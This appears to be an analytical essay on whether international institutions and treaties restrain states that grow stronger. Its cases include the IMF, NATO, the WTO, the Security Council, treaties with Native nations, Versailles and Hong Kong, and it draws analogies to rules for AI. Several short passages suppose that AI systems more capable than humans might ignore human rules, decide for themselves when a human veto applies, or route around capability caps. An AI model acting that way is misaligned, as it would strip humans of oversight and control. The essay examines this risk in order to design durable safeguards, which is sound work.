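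An 1888 convention guaranteeing ships of every nation passage through the Suez Canal survived the British defeat, and Egypt reaffirmed it in 1957. Egypt wanted the tolls, so most shipping did not need British troops to keep the canal open. But Israel could not rely on the convention, because Egypt had been stopping Israeli ships for years.

### What Britain kept

Britain kept open sea lanes and, after 1945, relatively open trade, mainly because the United States wanted them too. Rules alone secured less. They gave Britain equal tolls at Panama and delayed the end of imperial preference, and in both cases it helped that Washington wanted something from London. (Britain's permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council is a more durable legal privilege.)

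London remained a financial centre through its own strengths, even after the dollar displaced sterling as the leading currency. From the late 1950s its banks built a large business in dollar deposits, helped by lighter regulation than in New York. London still handles more than a third of the world's foreign-exchange trading.

Britain relied on alliance for its defence, above all NATO, but its experience with nuclear weapons shows that a stronger ally's promise could fail on its own. British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the war, and in 1944 Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that full cooperation would continue after the war. Congress, which did not know of the agreement, ended most of the cooperation by law in 1946. Britain then built its own atomic bomb, tested in 1952, and a hydrogen bomb, tested in 1957. In 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons secrets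 again.

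## What has become of the institutions founded after 1945?

Unlike Britain, which lost its lead to one successor, the United States is still the strongest member of almost every institution it helped to found after 1945. But in 2025 and 2026 it began to leave some of them and ignore the rules of others. This is a more direct test of whether institutions can bind a powerful state than a hegemon's decline is. A declining state may keep the rules because it can no longer withstand the consequences of breaking them, whereas a state that is still the strongest will keep them against its wishes only if something binds it.

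### The International Monetary Fund

The Fund's original job was to oversee the fixed exchange rates agreed at Bretton Woods. A member needed the Fund's approval to change the value of its currency by more than 10 per cent, and could borrow from the Fund during a temporary shortage of foreign currency. The United States sold gold to foreign governments at \$35 an ounce.

By 1971 those governments held several times as many dollars as the American gold reserve could cover. On 15 August President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports, to press other countries into raising the value of their currencies. He had not consulted the Fund, whose managing director, Pierre-Paul Schweitzer, watched the announcement on television at the US Treasury. A new set of fixed rates soon broke down, and by March 1973 the main currencies were floating. Members amended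 the Fund's articles in 1978 to make floating rates legal.

The Fund had lost its central rule, but it still had money, economists and more than a hundred member governments, and it found other work. It lent Britain \$3.9 billion after the pound fell in 1976. When Mexico could not pay its debts in 1982, the Fund became the main organiser of rescues for indebted developing countries. It later lent to former communist states, to Asian countries in the crisis of 1997 and to Greece from 2010.

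The International Monetary Fund has survived, but the system of fixed exchange rates it was meant to uphold has not. The Fund constrains countries that need its money, because they usually have to promise policy changes first, but it hardly constrains the United States, which can borrow in its own currency and ignore the Fund's advice. Weaker members do get emergency loans that private lenders would refuse, though richer members largely decide the terms.

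Richer members make the decisions at the International Monetary Fund because votes depend mainly on quotas, the sums that members pay in. The United States began with about a third of the votes. As its share fell towards a fifth, members raised the majority needed to amend the Fund's articles from 80 to 85 per cent, which let the United States keep its veto.

| Member | Share of IMF votes (%) | Share of world output, 2025 (%) |
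|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5 | 26 |
| Japan | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| China | 6.1 | 17 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| France | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| India | 2.6 | 3.5 |

These output figures are IMF estimates at market exchange rates. China's share of output is nearly three times its share of votes. The United States also has a smaller share of votes than of output, but any share above 15 per cent is enough for a veto. In December 2023 the Fund's governors approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas that left every member's share unchanged.

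### Members that can go elsewhere

In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that some organisations adjust quickly to new powers while others barely change because their members have different outside options. A dissatisfied member can force change if it could get much of what it wants elsewhere.

Suppose a rising member gets 6 from an organisation on the present terms, and the other members would lose 5 if it left. If it could get 8 elsewhere, it will stay only if its terms improve by at least 2, and the others would gain by offering that. If it could get only 4 elsewhere, its threat to leave isn't credible, and the others can keep the old terms even if its economy has doubled.

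Outside options differ by field. Any government with money to spare can finance a dam or a railway abroad, so the World Bank has always had competitors. The International Monetary Fund's emergency lending to governments is harder to copy, because a lender needs a very large sum of money and enough authority to impose conditions on a borrower. Lipscy therefore expected the Bank to adjust faster than the Fund. The two make a good comparison because governments founded them together, with nearly the same members and similar voting rules.

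Both Japan and China did rise faster in the Bank than in the Fund. Japan became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach second place in the Fund, level with Germany, until 1992. A 2010 reform moved China up to third place in the Bank, but the matching change in the Fund did not take effect until 2016. The US Congress caused most of this second delay by taking five years to approve the Fund's reform. That fits the theory if Congress felt safe in waiting, but Congress may just have been slow.

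Lipscy also studied Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first international communications satellites. In 1964 the United States held 61 per cent of its votes. European countries could plausibly build satellites of their own, and the American share fell below half within about ten years.

China has also been creating alternatives to these institutions. It founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 with 57 members, including Britain. *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (Horn, Parks and colleagues, 2023) counted \$240 billion in Chinese rescue loans to 22 countries between 2008 and 2021. The main Asian alternative to the Fund, a regional pool of emergency credit called the Chiang Mai Initiative, is much weaker. Its members had never drawn on it by 2025, and they can borrow their full allowance only if they also have a programme with the Fund.

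Lipscy's theory explains why institutions survive better than it explains how they restrain their members. A party that becomes strong enough to build an alternative can demand better terms, and the institution lasts because the other members make concessions. A rising power with no alternative would have to accept the old terms, but the strongest parties usually have the most alternatives.

### NATO after its enemy disappeared

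NATO outlived the Soviet Union, contrary to realists' expectations, and now has 32 members. In *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, Wallander (2000) thought Keohane's point that old institutions are easier to keep than new ones are to build could not by itself explain NATO's survival, since it would also have applied to the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved.

Wallander divided an institution's assets (its rules, procedures and shared equipment) into specific and general ones. A specific asset does one job well and is of little use for others. A naval base is specific because it is useful only near its location, while an aircraft carrier is general because it can go wherever a crisis is. She predicted that an institution would survive the loss of its original purpose if it had general assets, or specific ones that suited its members' new problems.

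NATO's nuclear strategy and the troops along the border between the two Germanies were specific to the Soviet threat. Its joint headquarters, fuel and communications standards, and decision-making procedures could be used for other purposes. Other arrangements, such as the joint command over West German forces, dealt with mistrust among the allies.

If she was right, NATO in the 1990s should have shed the first group and built on the other two. The United States cut its forces in Europe from 325,000 troops to 100,000, and NATO cut its shorter-range nuclear weapons there by 80 per cent. In 1990 the allies kept 70 to 90 per cent of their units ready to move within two days. By 1999 they kept only 35 to 60 per cent ready to move within thirty days.

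NATO's general assets proved useful in Bosnia after a bad start. The alliance had planned and trained only for a Soviet attack, and governments were reluctant to send it into a civil war. Once they decided to act, they already had a headquarters whose staff had worked together for years. One American official told Wallander that without the common standards "the nozzles would not fit" when allied forces tried to refuel one another.

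NATO may have survived simply because the United States wanted it to. Wallander replied that the European Union also adapted well in the 1990s, although Washington was at best indifferent to it. The EU's example shows that institutions can adapt without American backing, but not that NATO could have. She accepted that American priorities and forces were essential in Bosnia, and one official admitted to her that the US Air Force had carried out 85 per cent of the Kosovo mission. Most of her interviewees were American officials who had worked on NATO's adaptation, so they had some reason to think well of its procedures.

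Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made many of the discarded assets useful again. NATO has since had to rebuild its capacity to defend territory against a large army, while the United States, its strongest member, has been reducing its contribution.

In May 2026 the United States announced that it would withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany, after President Trump quarrelled with Chancellor Friedrich Merz over the American war with Iran. Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO chief says US troop withdrawals from Europe won't hurt defenses* (2026) adds that Trump had repeatedly threatened to consider leaving NATO. On 3 June the United States told its allies that in a crisis it would no longer supply an aircraft carrier, refuelling aircraft and dozens of fighters. It would keep its nuclear weapons in Europe, according to WTOP News' *NATO chief downplays US military cutbacks as top commander makes backup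 plans* (2026).

Five weeks later, *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (NATO, 2026) reaffirmed the same governments' "ironclad commitment" to defend one another. Article 5 of the 1949 treaty contains that commitment. It treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all, but lets each ally decide what help to send. The United States can therefore comply with Article 5 while sending much less help. The allies have invoked the article only once, in support of the United States, their strongest member, after the attacks of September 2001.

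American law has restrained the president more than NATO's own rules have. In 2023 Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress has also set a minimum of 76,000 American troops in Europe, where there are now about 80,000. But the minimum applied only to money for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026 (Großwald, *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe*, 2026).

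The large cut in that headline now looks less likely. *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that in mid-November officials expected about 5,000 troops to leave, because Washington was pleased with higher European military spending. Diplomats then said the final decision would probably slip to 2027. The Europeans appear to have kept the troops by spending more on their militaries, as Washington had asked.

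Denmark's experience shows that membership only partly protects a small ally from a large one. Trump wanted Greenland, which belongs to the Danish kingdom. In September 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that gave American forces wider rights to enter, fly over and build bases on the island. Greenland kept its status, the Bulgarian news site Fakti reported in *Trump* (2026), so Denmark kept its sovereignty but had to make concessions to its own protector.

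### Trade, with and without a court

GATT began in 1947 with 23 members and gradually cut tariffs among a much larger group. Its system for settling disputes was weak because any member could block a ruling, including the one that had lost. When governments replaced GATT with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, they made rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, rejected them. The losing side could appeal to a new Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case.

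For a time these rules constrained the United States. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about \$2.2 billion of American goods. Bush lifted the tariffs in December.

Antigua and Barbuda had less success against the United States. It won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to \$21 million a year. The United States had still not settled more than fifteen years later. Both complainants had the law on their side, but only the European Union could threaten enough economic harm to make the United States comply.

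China joined the WTO in December 2001, after fifteen years of negotiation and on stricter terms than most earlier members had accepted. It cut its tariffs, and its share of world goods exports rose from about 4 per cent to more than 14. When China lost a WTO case, it generally changed the measure at issue, at least on paper. American officials complained that the rules barely restricted China's subsidies and state-owned firms, which they thought mattered most. China had become a great trading power largely within the rules, and the United States came to see that as a reason to abandon them.

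American governments of both parties also objected to the Appellate Body, accusing it of inventing obligations that members had never accepted, especially limits on duties against goods sold abroad below their normal price. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the first Trump administration then blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear a case. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

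A government that loses a World Trade Organization (WTO) case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The European Union, China and others responded in 2020 by setting up an arbitration arrangement to hear appeals among themselves, and more than fifty WTO members have joined. The United States, which left the Appellate Body without judges by blocking appointments, has not joined and so is not bound by the arrangement.

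In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs of 10 to 50 per cent that varied by country, contrary to both the most-favoured-nation rule and the limits the United States had accepted on its own tariffs. That December his officials told other WTO members that the most-favoured-nation rule no longer suited the times. As of late 2026, the Appellate Body still has no judges. The United States is still a WTO member and continues to introduce new tariffs, including those on Canadian goods in August.

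Most other governments have nevertheless kept trading with one another on the old terms. The WTO estimated in 2025 that about 72 per cent of world goods trade still took place under most-favoured-nation tariffs, down from about 80 per cent. The rules therefore still protect many weaker countries from one another, but do little to protect them from the United States.

### The Security Council's locked door

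The United Nations Security Council is the clearest case of a legal privilege outlasting power. In 1945 the Charter gave permanent seats and vetoes to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Germany, Japan and India now have larger economies than Britain or France, but none has a permanent seat.

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly, now 129 of 193 members. Two thirds of all members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so no majority can take a permanent seat from a state that objects. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan campaigned together for permanent seats in 2005, but their proposal never came to a vote, partly because their neighbours opposed them.

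The UN Security Council still has the same five permanent seats. An amendment that took effect in 1965 raised the number of temporary members from six to ten. In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the communist government in Beijing, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat. Neither change required an amendment, because each only settled which government held an existing seat.

The amendment rule worked because it gave the states it protected control over their own protection. That control is stronger than a promise by other states to leave the seats alone. If AI systems became more capable than humans, humans would want a right that the AI systems could not lawfully remove, and the amendment rule is about as close as international law comes to one.

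But a permanent seat may lose much of its value. Britain and France last used their vetoes in December 1989. A veto can stop the Council from authorising a war but cannot stop a powerful state from fighting without authorisation, as the United States did in Iraq. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine, it vetoed a resolution against the invasion. The Council has protected weaker states mainly when none of the five permanent members objected, though it has protected those members' own status very well.

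India and Japan cannot easily force a change by leaving, because no other body can make decisions on war and peace that bind nearly every state. Lipscy's theory would therefore predict rigid rules. States strong enough to act alone have a different outside option, and they use it to bypass the Council instead of reforming it.

### The American withdrawals

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (Executive Order 14155) and the Paris climate agreement (Executive Order 14162). Both departures took effect in January 2026, after a year's notice. Executive Order 14199, of 4 February 2025, ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and began a review of all the country's treaties and memberships in international organisations. In July 2025 the government announced that it would also leave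 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational body, at the end of 2026.

After the review, Trump signed a memorandum on 7 January 2026 directing his government to withdraw from 66 more bodies, 31 of them within the United Nations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes them as contrary to American security, prosperity or sovereignty.

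The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) gives the full list, which is less sweeping than its length suggests. It includes the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European highway laboratories. Many of the UN entries are offices or committees that no member can leave separately, so withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. About a quarter of the 66 entries deal with climate, energy or the environment. The most important of these is the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

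The withdrawal list does not include the IMF, the World Bank, the WTO, NATO or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The United States has stayed in the bodies where it has a veto or a commanding military position, and in the WTO, where it has already disabled the court that ruled against it. The memorandum keeps the review open, so more withdrawals may follow.

Leaving had few consequences for the United States in the short run. Ikenberry had expected a long-standing member to lose a lot by leaving, and the openness of American politics to slow any departure. But the president met few obstacles apart from the notice periods. When the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948, Congress made payment of the country's dues a condition of leaving, yet the United States left owing about \$260 million, by the organisation's count.

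Other governments mostly stayed in the institutions that the United States chose to leave. In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization raised their compulsory contributions by 20 per cent and adopted an agreement on pandemics with no votes against. China promised the organisation \$500 million over five years. Only Argentina announced that it would also leave. Even so, the organisation had to cut its planned budget by about a fifth. By the end of 2025 no country had followed the United States in leaving the Paris agreement.

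China has defended many existing institutions and has also tried to create new ones, with only partial success, according to He and colleagues. This is roughly what Keohane's theory would predict. It may also be an easy way for China to look responsible while the United States does not.

### Whose order was it?

Advocates of the first reading, of whom Ikenberry is the best known, say that the order is outliving American support. The arbitration of trade appeals and the new money for the World Health Organization are both evidence for this, because in each case other governments kept something running after its founder had turned against it.

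On the second reading, American power, rather than the institutions, maintained the postwar order all along. The historian Niall Ferguson, interviewed by Nathan Gardels in *America Is In A Late Republic Stage Like Rome*, calls the liberal international order an illusion. In his view, two empires competed for power after 1945, and the United States never stopped acting as an empire. He sees Trump as different from earlier presidents mainly in being open about it.

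Skidelsky gives a more careful version, granting that treaties have some binding force because states gain from making their relations predictable. But he thinks the rules depended on a leading power that would enforce them and could break them whenever it liked. Enforcement also drained that power of the resources it needed, so the order was bound to destroy itself in time. He proposes that a group of leading powers take over enforcement.

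Like Strange, DeLong thinks American hegemony had not ended when Keohane wrote in 1984. He argues that it was growing again at the time and did not fall below its 1970s level until 2016. If he is right, the post-war institutions have had only about ten years without a reliable hegemon, and Krasner's lags could easily keep them going that long.

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, admitted that governments had always known the story of a rules-based order was partly false, because the strongest countries exempted themselves when it suited them. He also urged middle-sized powers to build new arrangements together rather than wait for the old order to return.

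The two readings differ on what other states will do without American support, and so far that has depended on what needs replacing. Governments have replaced American money and judges fairly quickly where many of them could share the task, but they are finding it much harder to replace American aircraft carriers and refuelling planes.

There is less disagreement about whether the institutions bound the United States. Ferguson and Skidelsky think they did not. The evidence from trade and health suggests that other states can preserve rules among themselves even when they cannot hold the strongest state to them. The Bush administration withdrew its steel tariffs in 2003 because the European Union was ready to retaliate. By 2025 many governments preferred to negotiate. That July the European Union accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports and dropped its plans to retaliate.

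## What happens to rules when the party they restrain grows much stronger?

Until recently, the institutions founded after 1945 seldom required the United States to give up anything it badly wanted. Rules for AI systems may have a harder task, because they would have to restrain a party that could later ignore them. States have made such rules too. The United States guaranteed land to Native American nations when some of those nations could still defeat its armies. The victors of the First World War limited Germany's forces while Germany was weak. In 1984 China promised Britain that it would preserve Hong Kong's way of life for fifty years after taking the territory back. China's economy was then a little over half the size of Britain's, and by 2020 it was more than five times as large.

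The German case is the closest to AI because the stronger side wrote the limits to keep the other side from becoming dangerous. The United States, by contrast, drafted most of its own treaties with tribes, and China largely set the terms for Hong Kong. Both countries chose the promises they later had the power to break, which should have made those promises easier to keep.

### American treaties with Native nations

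The early treaties between the United States and Native American nations were bargains between parties that could hurt each other. Under the Treaty of Hopewell (1785), the Cherokees could punish as they pleased any American who settled on their land and would not leave within six months. In 1791 the United States guaranteed the Cherokees all the land they had not ceded. That November an alliance of tribes north of the Ohio River killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle.

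Even then the government struggled to make its own citizens comply. In the 1780s General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from land that treaties guaranteed to tribes, but more kept coming, according to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*.

The balance of power then shifted quickly toward the United States. The American population grew from 3.9 million in 1790 to 12.9 million in 1830, when there were perhaps 16,000 Cherokees in the East. After the War of 1812, Britain stopped backing the tribes against the United States, and they had no other ally of comparable strength.

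In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling measured how treaties with the tribes changed as the United States grew stronger. He collected almost 600 treaties and agreements signed between 1784 and 1911 and used a computer to place them on a single scale. The program compared the texts by the short strings of characters they shared, which preserves some of the word order that a word count loses. Spirling checked the scale against the words in the treaties and against well-known examples, and found that it ran from mild to harsh, according to how much land and other resources a tribe gave up.

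Spirling found little sign that the terms of US treaties with American Indians changed after 1871, when Congress took from the president the power to negotiate them. The terms had already become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. In a summary of the work, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s* (2014), Spirling concludes that institutional arrangements make little difference to a weaker party that faces overwhelming power.

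That conclusion goes further than his evidence. The reform of 1871 changed who negotiated for the United States but gave the tribes no new protection, so its small effect doesn't show that a rule designed to protect them would also have failed. The texts also record what tribes agreed to, not what the United States then did. But the study shows how a stronger party can get what it wants without openly breaking a rule, by pressing the weaker one to sign a new agreement.

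The law did not protect the Cherokees' land once the United States had grown much stronger than they were. In 1830 Congress authorised the president to exchange land west of the Mississippi for tribal land in the East. Georgia had already extended its laws over the Cherokees, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that those laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without their government's authority, signed a treaty that gave up all the nation's eastern land. Most Cherokees objected, but the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers drove most of the remaining Cherokees west, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died.

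### From the end of treaty-making to *McGirt*

An 1861 treaty with the Arapaho and Cheyenne let the president, with Congress's consent, change the terms of their earlier treaties. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with tribes, partly because the House of Representatives resented paying for agreements that only the Senate approved. The law that did this also ended the recognition of tribes as independent nations. American Indian magazine's *1871* reports that it left about 368 ratified treaties in force. According to *Treaties and Treaty Making*, officials continued to sign "agreements" with tribes, and the old treaties kept the force of law.

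*Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) shows how little protection a treaty could give a tribe. Under an 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche, a sale of reservation land required the signatures of three quarters of the adult men. Federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale in 1892 but fell short of that number, and in 1900 Congress approved a modified version anyway. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe and that judges would not question its motives. By then the government had opened about two million acres to settlers.

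The three-quarters clause resembled the amendment rule that protects permanent seats on the UN Security Council, because it gave the weaker party control over changes to its own protection. It failed because Congress could decide for itself whether the treaty still applied. A human veto over changes to the rules for AI would have the same weakness if AI systems decided when the veto applied.

The treaties regained some of their force in the twentieth century. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half the salmon catch, and five years later the Supreme Court largely agreed. In 1980 the Court upheld an award of more than \$100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had seized in 1877 despite a treaty that required three quarters of the men to sign any cession of land. The Sioux have refused the money because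 they want the land.

*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) went further. Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, argued that Oklahoma had no right to try him because his crime took place on the Creek Nation's reservation. Since 1907, the state had acted as if that reservation no longer existed. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had broken many promises to the Creeks but had never abolished the reservation, so the state could not prosecute Native Americans for serious crimes there. Oklahoma's courts soon applied the same reasoning to other reservations. Together with the Creek reservation, these cover more than 40 per cent of the state.

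The ruling changed who could prosecute whom, but it did not return any land, and Congress could still abolish the reservation by saying so clearly. In 2022 the Court restored some of Oklahoma's power by allowing it to prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. The treaties survived, but for most of a century they did little to constrain Oklahoma. They now protect the Creeks' legal authority much better than their ownership of the land.

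### Did removal cost the United States more than it gained?

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), the essayist Guive Assadi argues that AI systems that owned property would hesitate to seize human property, because a general fear of seizure would put their own holdings at risk. America's seizure of Native American tribes' land looks like evidence against him, so he questions whether taking all of it was in America's interest.

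Assadi thinks Thomas Jefferson had a better policy. Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming, after which they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. In Assadi's view, this worked well for the Cherokees. Jackson abandoned the policy, partly out of racism and partly because the government lacked the police to keep settlers out. Assadi believes the breach made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened the costly wars that followed.

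The break with Jefferson was less sharp than this suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would buy the tribes' land there as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. In 1803 he wrote privately that tribes in debt to government trading posts would pay by giving up land. The terms of treaties also hardened in the 1820s, before Jackson took office in 1829. The Cherokees had meanwhile done much of what Jefferson wanted. They farmed, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and started a newspaper in 1828, but they became less willing to sell land.

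Harmar's failed evictions support Assadi's point about weak policing. But in 1838 the government used about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen to remove the Cherokees, so by then its failure to protect them came more from a lack of will than a shortage of troops.

Assadi's claim about the cost to the government is better supported. The Seminoles of Florida resisted removal in a war that lasted from 1835 to 1842, killed about 1,500 American servicemen and cost at least \$30 million. Removal opened roughly 25 million acres in the South. At the minimum federal price of \$1.25 an acre, that land would have brought in about \$31 million, so this one war could have used up nearly all the proceeds.

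But a breach can be a bad deal for a country and still be a very good one for the people who push it through. The people who wanted the land did not pay most of these costs. By 1860, Mississippi and Alabama, where the Choctaws, Chickasaws and Creeks had lost most of their territory, were the two largest cotton-producing states. Planters and land speculators made fortunes from the cotton, and enslaved people did the work.

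Distrust also did not stop the tribes from signing treaties, because they were weak and had few alternatives. Jackson's administration concluded nearly 70. Broken promises may well have made the later wars on the Plains worse, but those wars also had other causes, and nobody can say how they would have gone without removal.

The history counts most against Assadi's wider argument. White Americans did not fear for their own property after the government took the tribes' land, because the exception clearly applied only to the tribes. Assadi accepts that AI systems might similarly settle on property rights for AI alone, but he thinks a long period in which humans and many kinds of AI work within the same institutions would make that less likely.

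### The limits on German arms

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers and banned conscription, tanks, submarines and military aircraft. It also kept German troops out of the Rhineland, the region next to France and Belgium. Allied inspectors supervised the destruction of German weapons, and Allied soldiers occupied the Rhineland as security.

These limits restrained a country with great potential strength. Germany had more than 60 million people, compared with about 40 million in France, and much more heavy industry. The treaty left most of these resources in place and was meant to stop Germany from using them to build an army.

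Germany cheated on the Treaty of Versailles from the start. It trained pilots and tank crews secretly in the Soviet Union and designed submarines through a company in the Netherlands. But large-scale rearmament had to wait. The inspectors left in 1927 and the last occupying troops in 1930, five years early. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. A year later he sent troops into the Rhineland.

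Germany was still weaker than its opponents when it sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936. The French army was larger and better equipped than the German one, and the theory of the commitment problem suggests that France should have fought before the balance changed. France had tried enforcement in 1923, when it occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over unpaid reparations. That weakened the franc and led to quarrels with Britain and the United States. In 1936 French generals overestimated the German force, and the French government would not act without Britain.

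The other victors had already become less willing to enforce the Treaty of Versailles. The US Senate refused to ratify it, and an Anglo-American promise to defend France lapsed as a result. Many people in Britain had come to think the limits unfair. In April 1935 Britain joined France and Italy in condemning German rearmament, but in June it signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 per cent as large as its own. Italy fell out with both countries after it invaded Ethiopia that October. Each government had reasons to leave enforcement to somebody else. Keohane saw the same difficulty in punishing members of a trade regime.

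The Treaty of Versailles delayed German rearmament. In 1933 Germany had no air force ready for war, few modern heavy weapons and no large reserve of trained young men. But the treaty also required soldiers to serve long terms, so that Germany could not train many men quickly. The army used those terms to make its few soldiers unusually professional, and they later trained a much larger force. A cap on one measure of AI capability could similarly push development into others.

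In 1990, when the wartime Allies agreed to its reunification, Germany accepted a new limit of 370,000 people on its armed forces. They now have about half that number, and the government's planned expansion would stay below the limit. Germany has complied easily because it has not wanted a larger force.

### The Joint Declaration on Hong Kong

Britain's lease on most of Hong Kong was due to end in 1997, and the rest could hardly have functioned without it. Under the Joint Declaration of 1984, China would take back the whole territory and allow it "a high degree of autonomy" in everything except defence and foreign affairs. Hong Kong would keep its courts, capitalist economy, and freedoms such as speech and assembly. China promised to leave these policies unchanged for fifty years. The two governments registered the agreement with the United Nations as a treaty, but it named no court or arbitrator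 to settle disputes.

China could have seized Hong Kong by force even in 1984. It held back mostly for economic reasons, which weakened as China grew. Hong Kong's output equalled about 18 per cent of mainland China's in 1997 and 10 per cent in 2003, but only a little over 2 per cent by 2020. In 2003 the Hong Kong government withdrew a security bill after about half a million people marched against it. In June 2020, after a year of large and sometimes violent protests, the authorities in Beijing imposed their own security law without going through Hong Kong's legislature.

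The law made secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces punishable by up to life in prison. *Apple Daily*, a newspaper critical of Beijing, closed in 2021 after police arrested its editors and the government froze its assets. China also rewrote the election rules that year. Voters now directly elect 20 of the legislature's 90 members, down from 35 of 70, and a committee vets the candidates.

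The British government regards the Joint Declaration as binding until 2047. It called the security law a clear and serious breach. By March 2021 it had declared two more breaches and said that China was in "ongoing non-compliance". The Chinese government replies that Britain has had no rights over Hong Kong since 1997, and that the declaration set out China's own policies, not promises to Britain. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document without practical significance. China also denies that it has abandoned Hong Kong's autonomy, and says the security law restored order.

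Britain has the better case that the Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong still applies, because China's promise to keep its policies there unchanged until 2047 cannot have expired in 1997. Some of the alleged breaches are more open to dispute. For instance, China promised that the legislature would be chosen through elections, but not that every adult could vote for every seat.

Britain has gained little leverage from being right. It has protected some Hong Kong residents by helping them leave, granting more than 200,000 visas through a route to citizenship for those with British overseas status. The United States ended Hong Kong's special trade treatment and imposed sanctions on officials, but China did not change course. Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs rules, low taxes and a separate seat at the World Trade Organization, all of which remain useful to China.

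### What the statistics on alliances show

Military alliances offer many more cases, because states have signed hundreds of them and the texts usually state what each ally must do. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds studied alliances tested by war between 1816 and 1944. States kept their commitments about 75 per cent of the time. Breaches were more likely if a member's power or policymaking process had changed since it signed. Major powers and non-democratic states were also more likely to violate their commitments, and Leeds argues that they lose less by doing so.

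*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006; a version appeared in 2007 as *Terminating Alliances*) examines how alliances end, in wartime or peacetime, using 304 two-member alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. One member broke the agreement in 105 cases, and both agreed to replace it with different obligations in 75. Another 47 alliances ran to their planned end, and 33 ended because an outside power conquered a member. The remaining 44 were still running or had passed into a new agreement with the same main obligations.

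Leeds and Savun then estimated the risk that an alliance would end early in a given year, if it had lasted until then. They counted power as having changed if either member's share of the world's military and economic capabilities was more than 10 per cent above or below its level at signing. A rise in share from 5 to 5.6 per cent would count. Such a change raised the risk of an early end by 88 per cent. If 4 in 100 similar alliances would otherwise have ended early in a year, 7 or 8 would do so after such a change.

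The effect was larger for breaches alone. Leeds and Savun's coefficient for them is 0.934, and since $e^{0.934} \approx 2.5$, the risk of a breach was about two and a half times as high after a change in power. The risk of renegotiation rose by about 30 per cent, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. A change in power seems to have led more reliably to breaches than to renegotiation.

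This evidence only partly supports the worry about rising parties. The measure combines gains and losses of power by either ally, so it cannot show that the ally who grew stronger broke the agreement. Leeds and Savun did not try to assign blame, because each side usually accused the other. They also found that alliances between a major power and a minor one were 59 per cent less likely to end in a breach than alliances between equals. An unequal agreement can apparently last if both sides knew about the inequality when they signed.

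The risk of a breach was 62 per cent lower when an alliance covered other matters, such as trade, which fits Keohane's argument about linked issues. Formal ratification made no clear difference. Alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime were about twice as likely to end in a breach, although Ikenberry's theory of binding would suggest the opposite. Leeds and Savun had no firm explanation for this. They studied only alliances between two states, which excluded NATO. States also choose these features to suit their circumstances, so governments that already trusted each other may have been more likely to add trade to their alliances.

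Later researchers have revised the overall rate of compliance more than they have tested the effect of power. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the record to 2003 and found that states honoured only 50 per cent of their commitments (66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards). *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) put the figure at about two thirds over two hundred years. It also found lower reliability among multilateral alliances after 1945, but a few closely related cases account for this.

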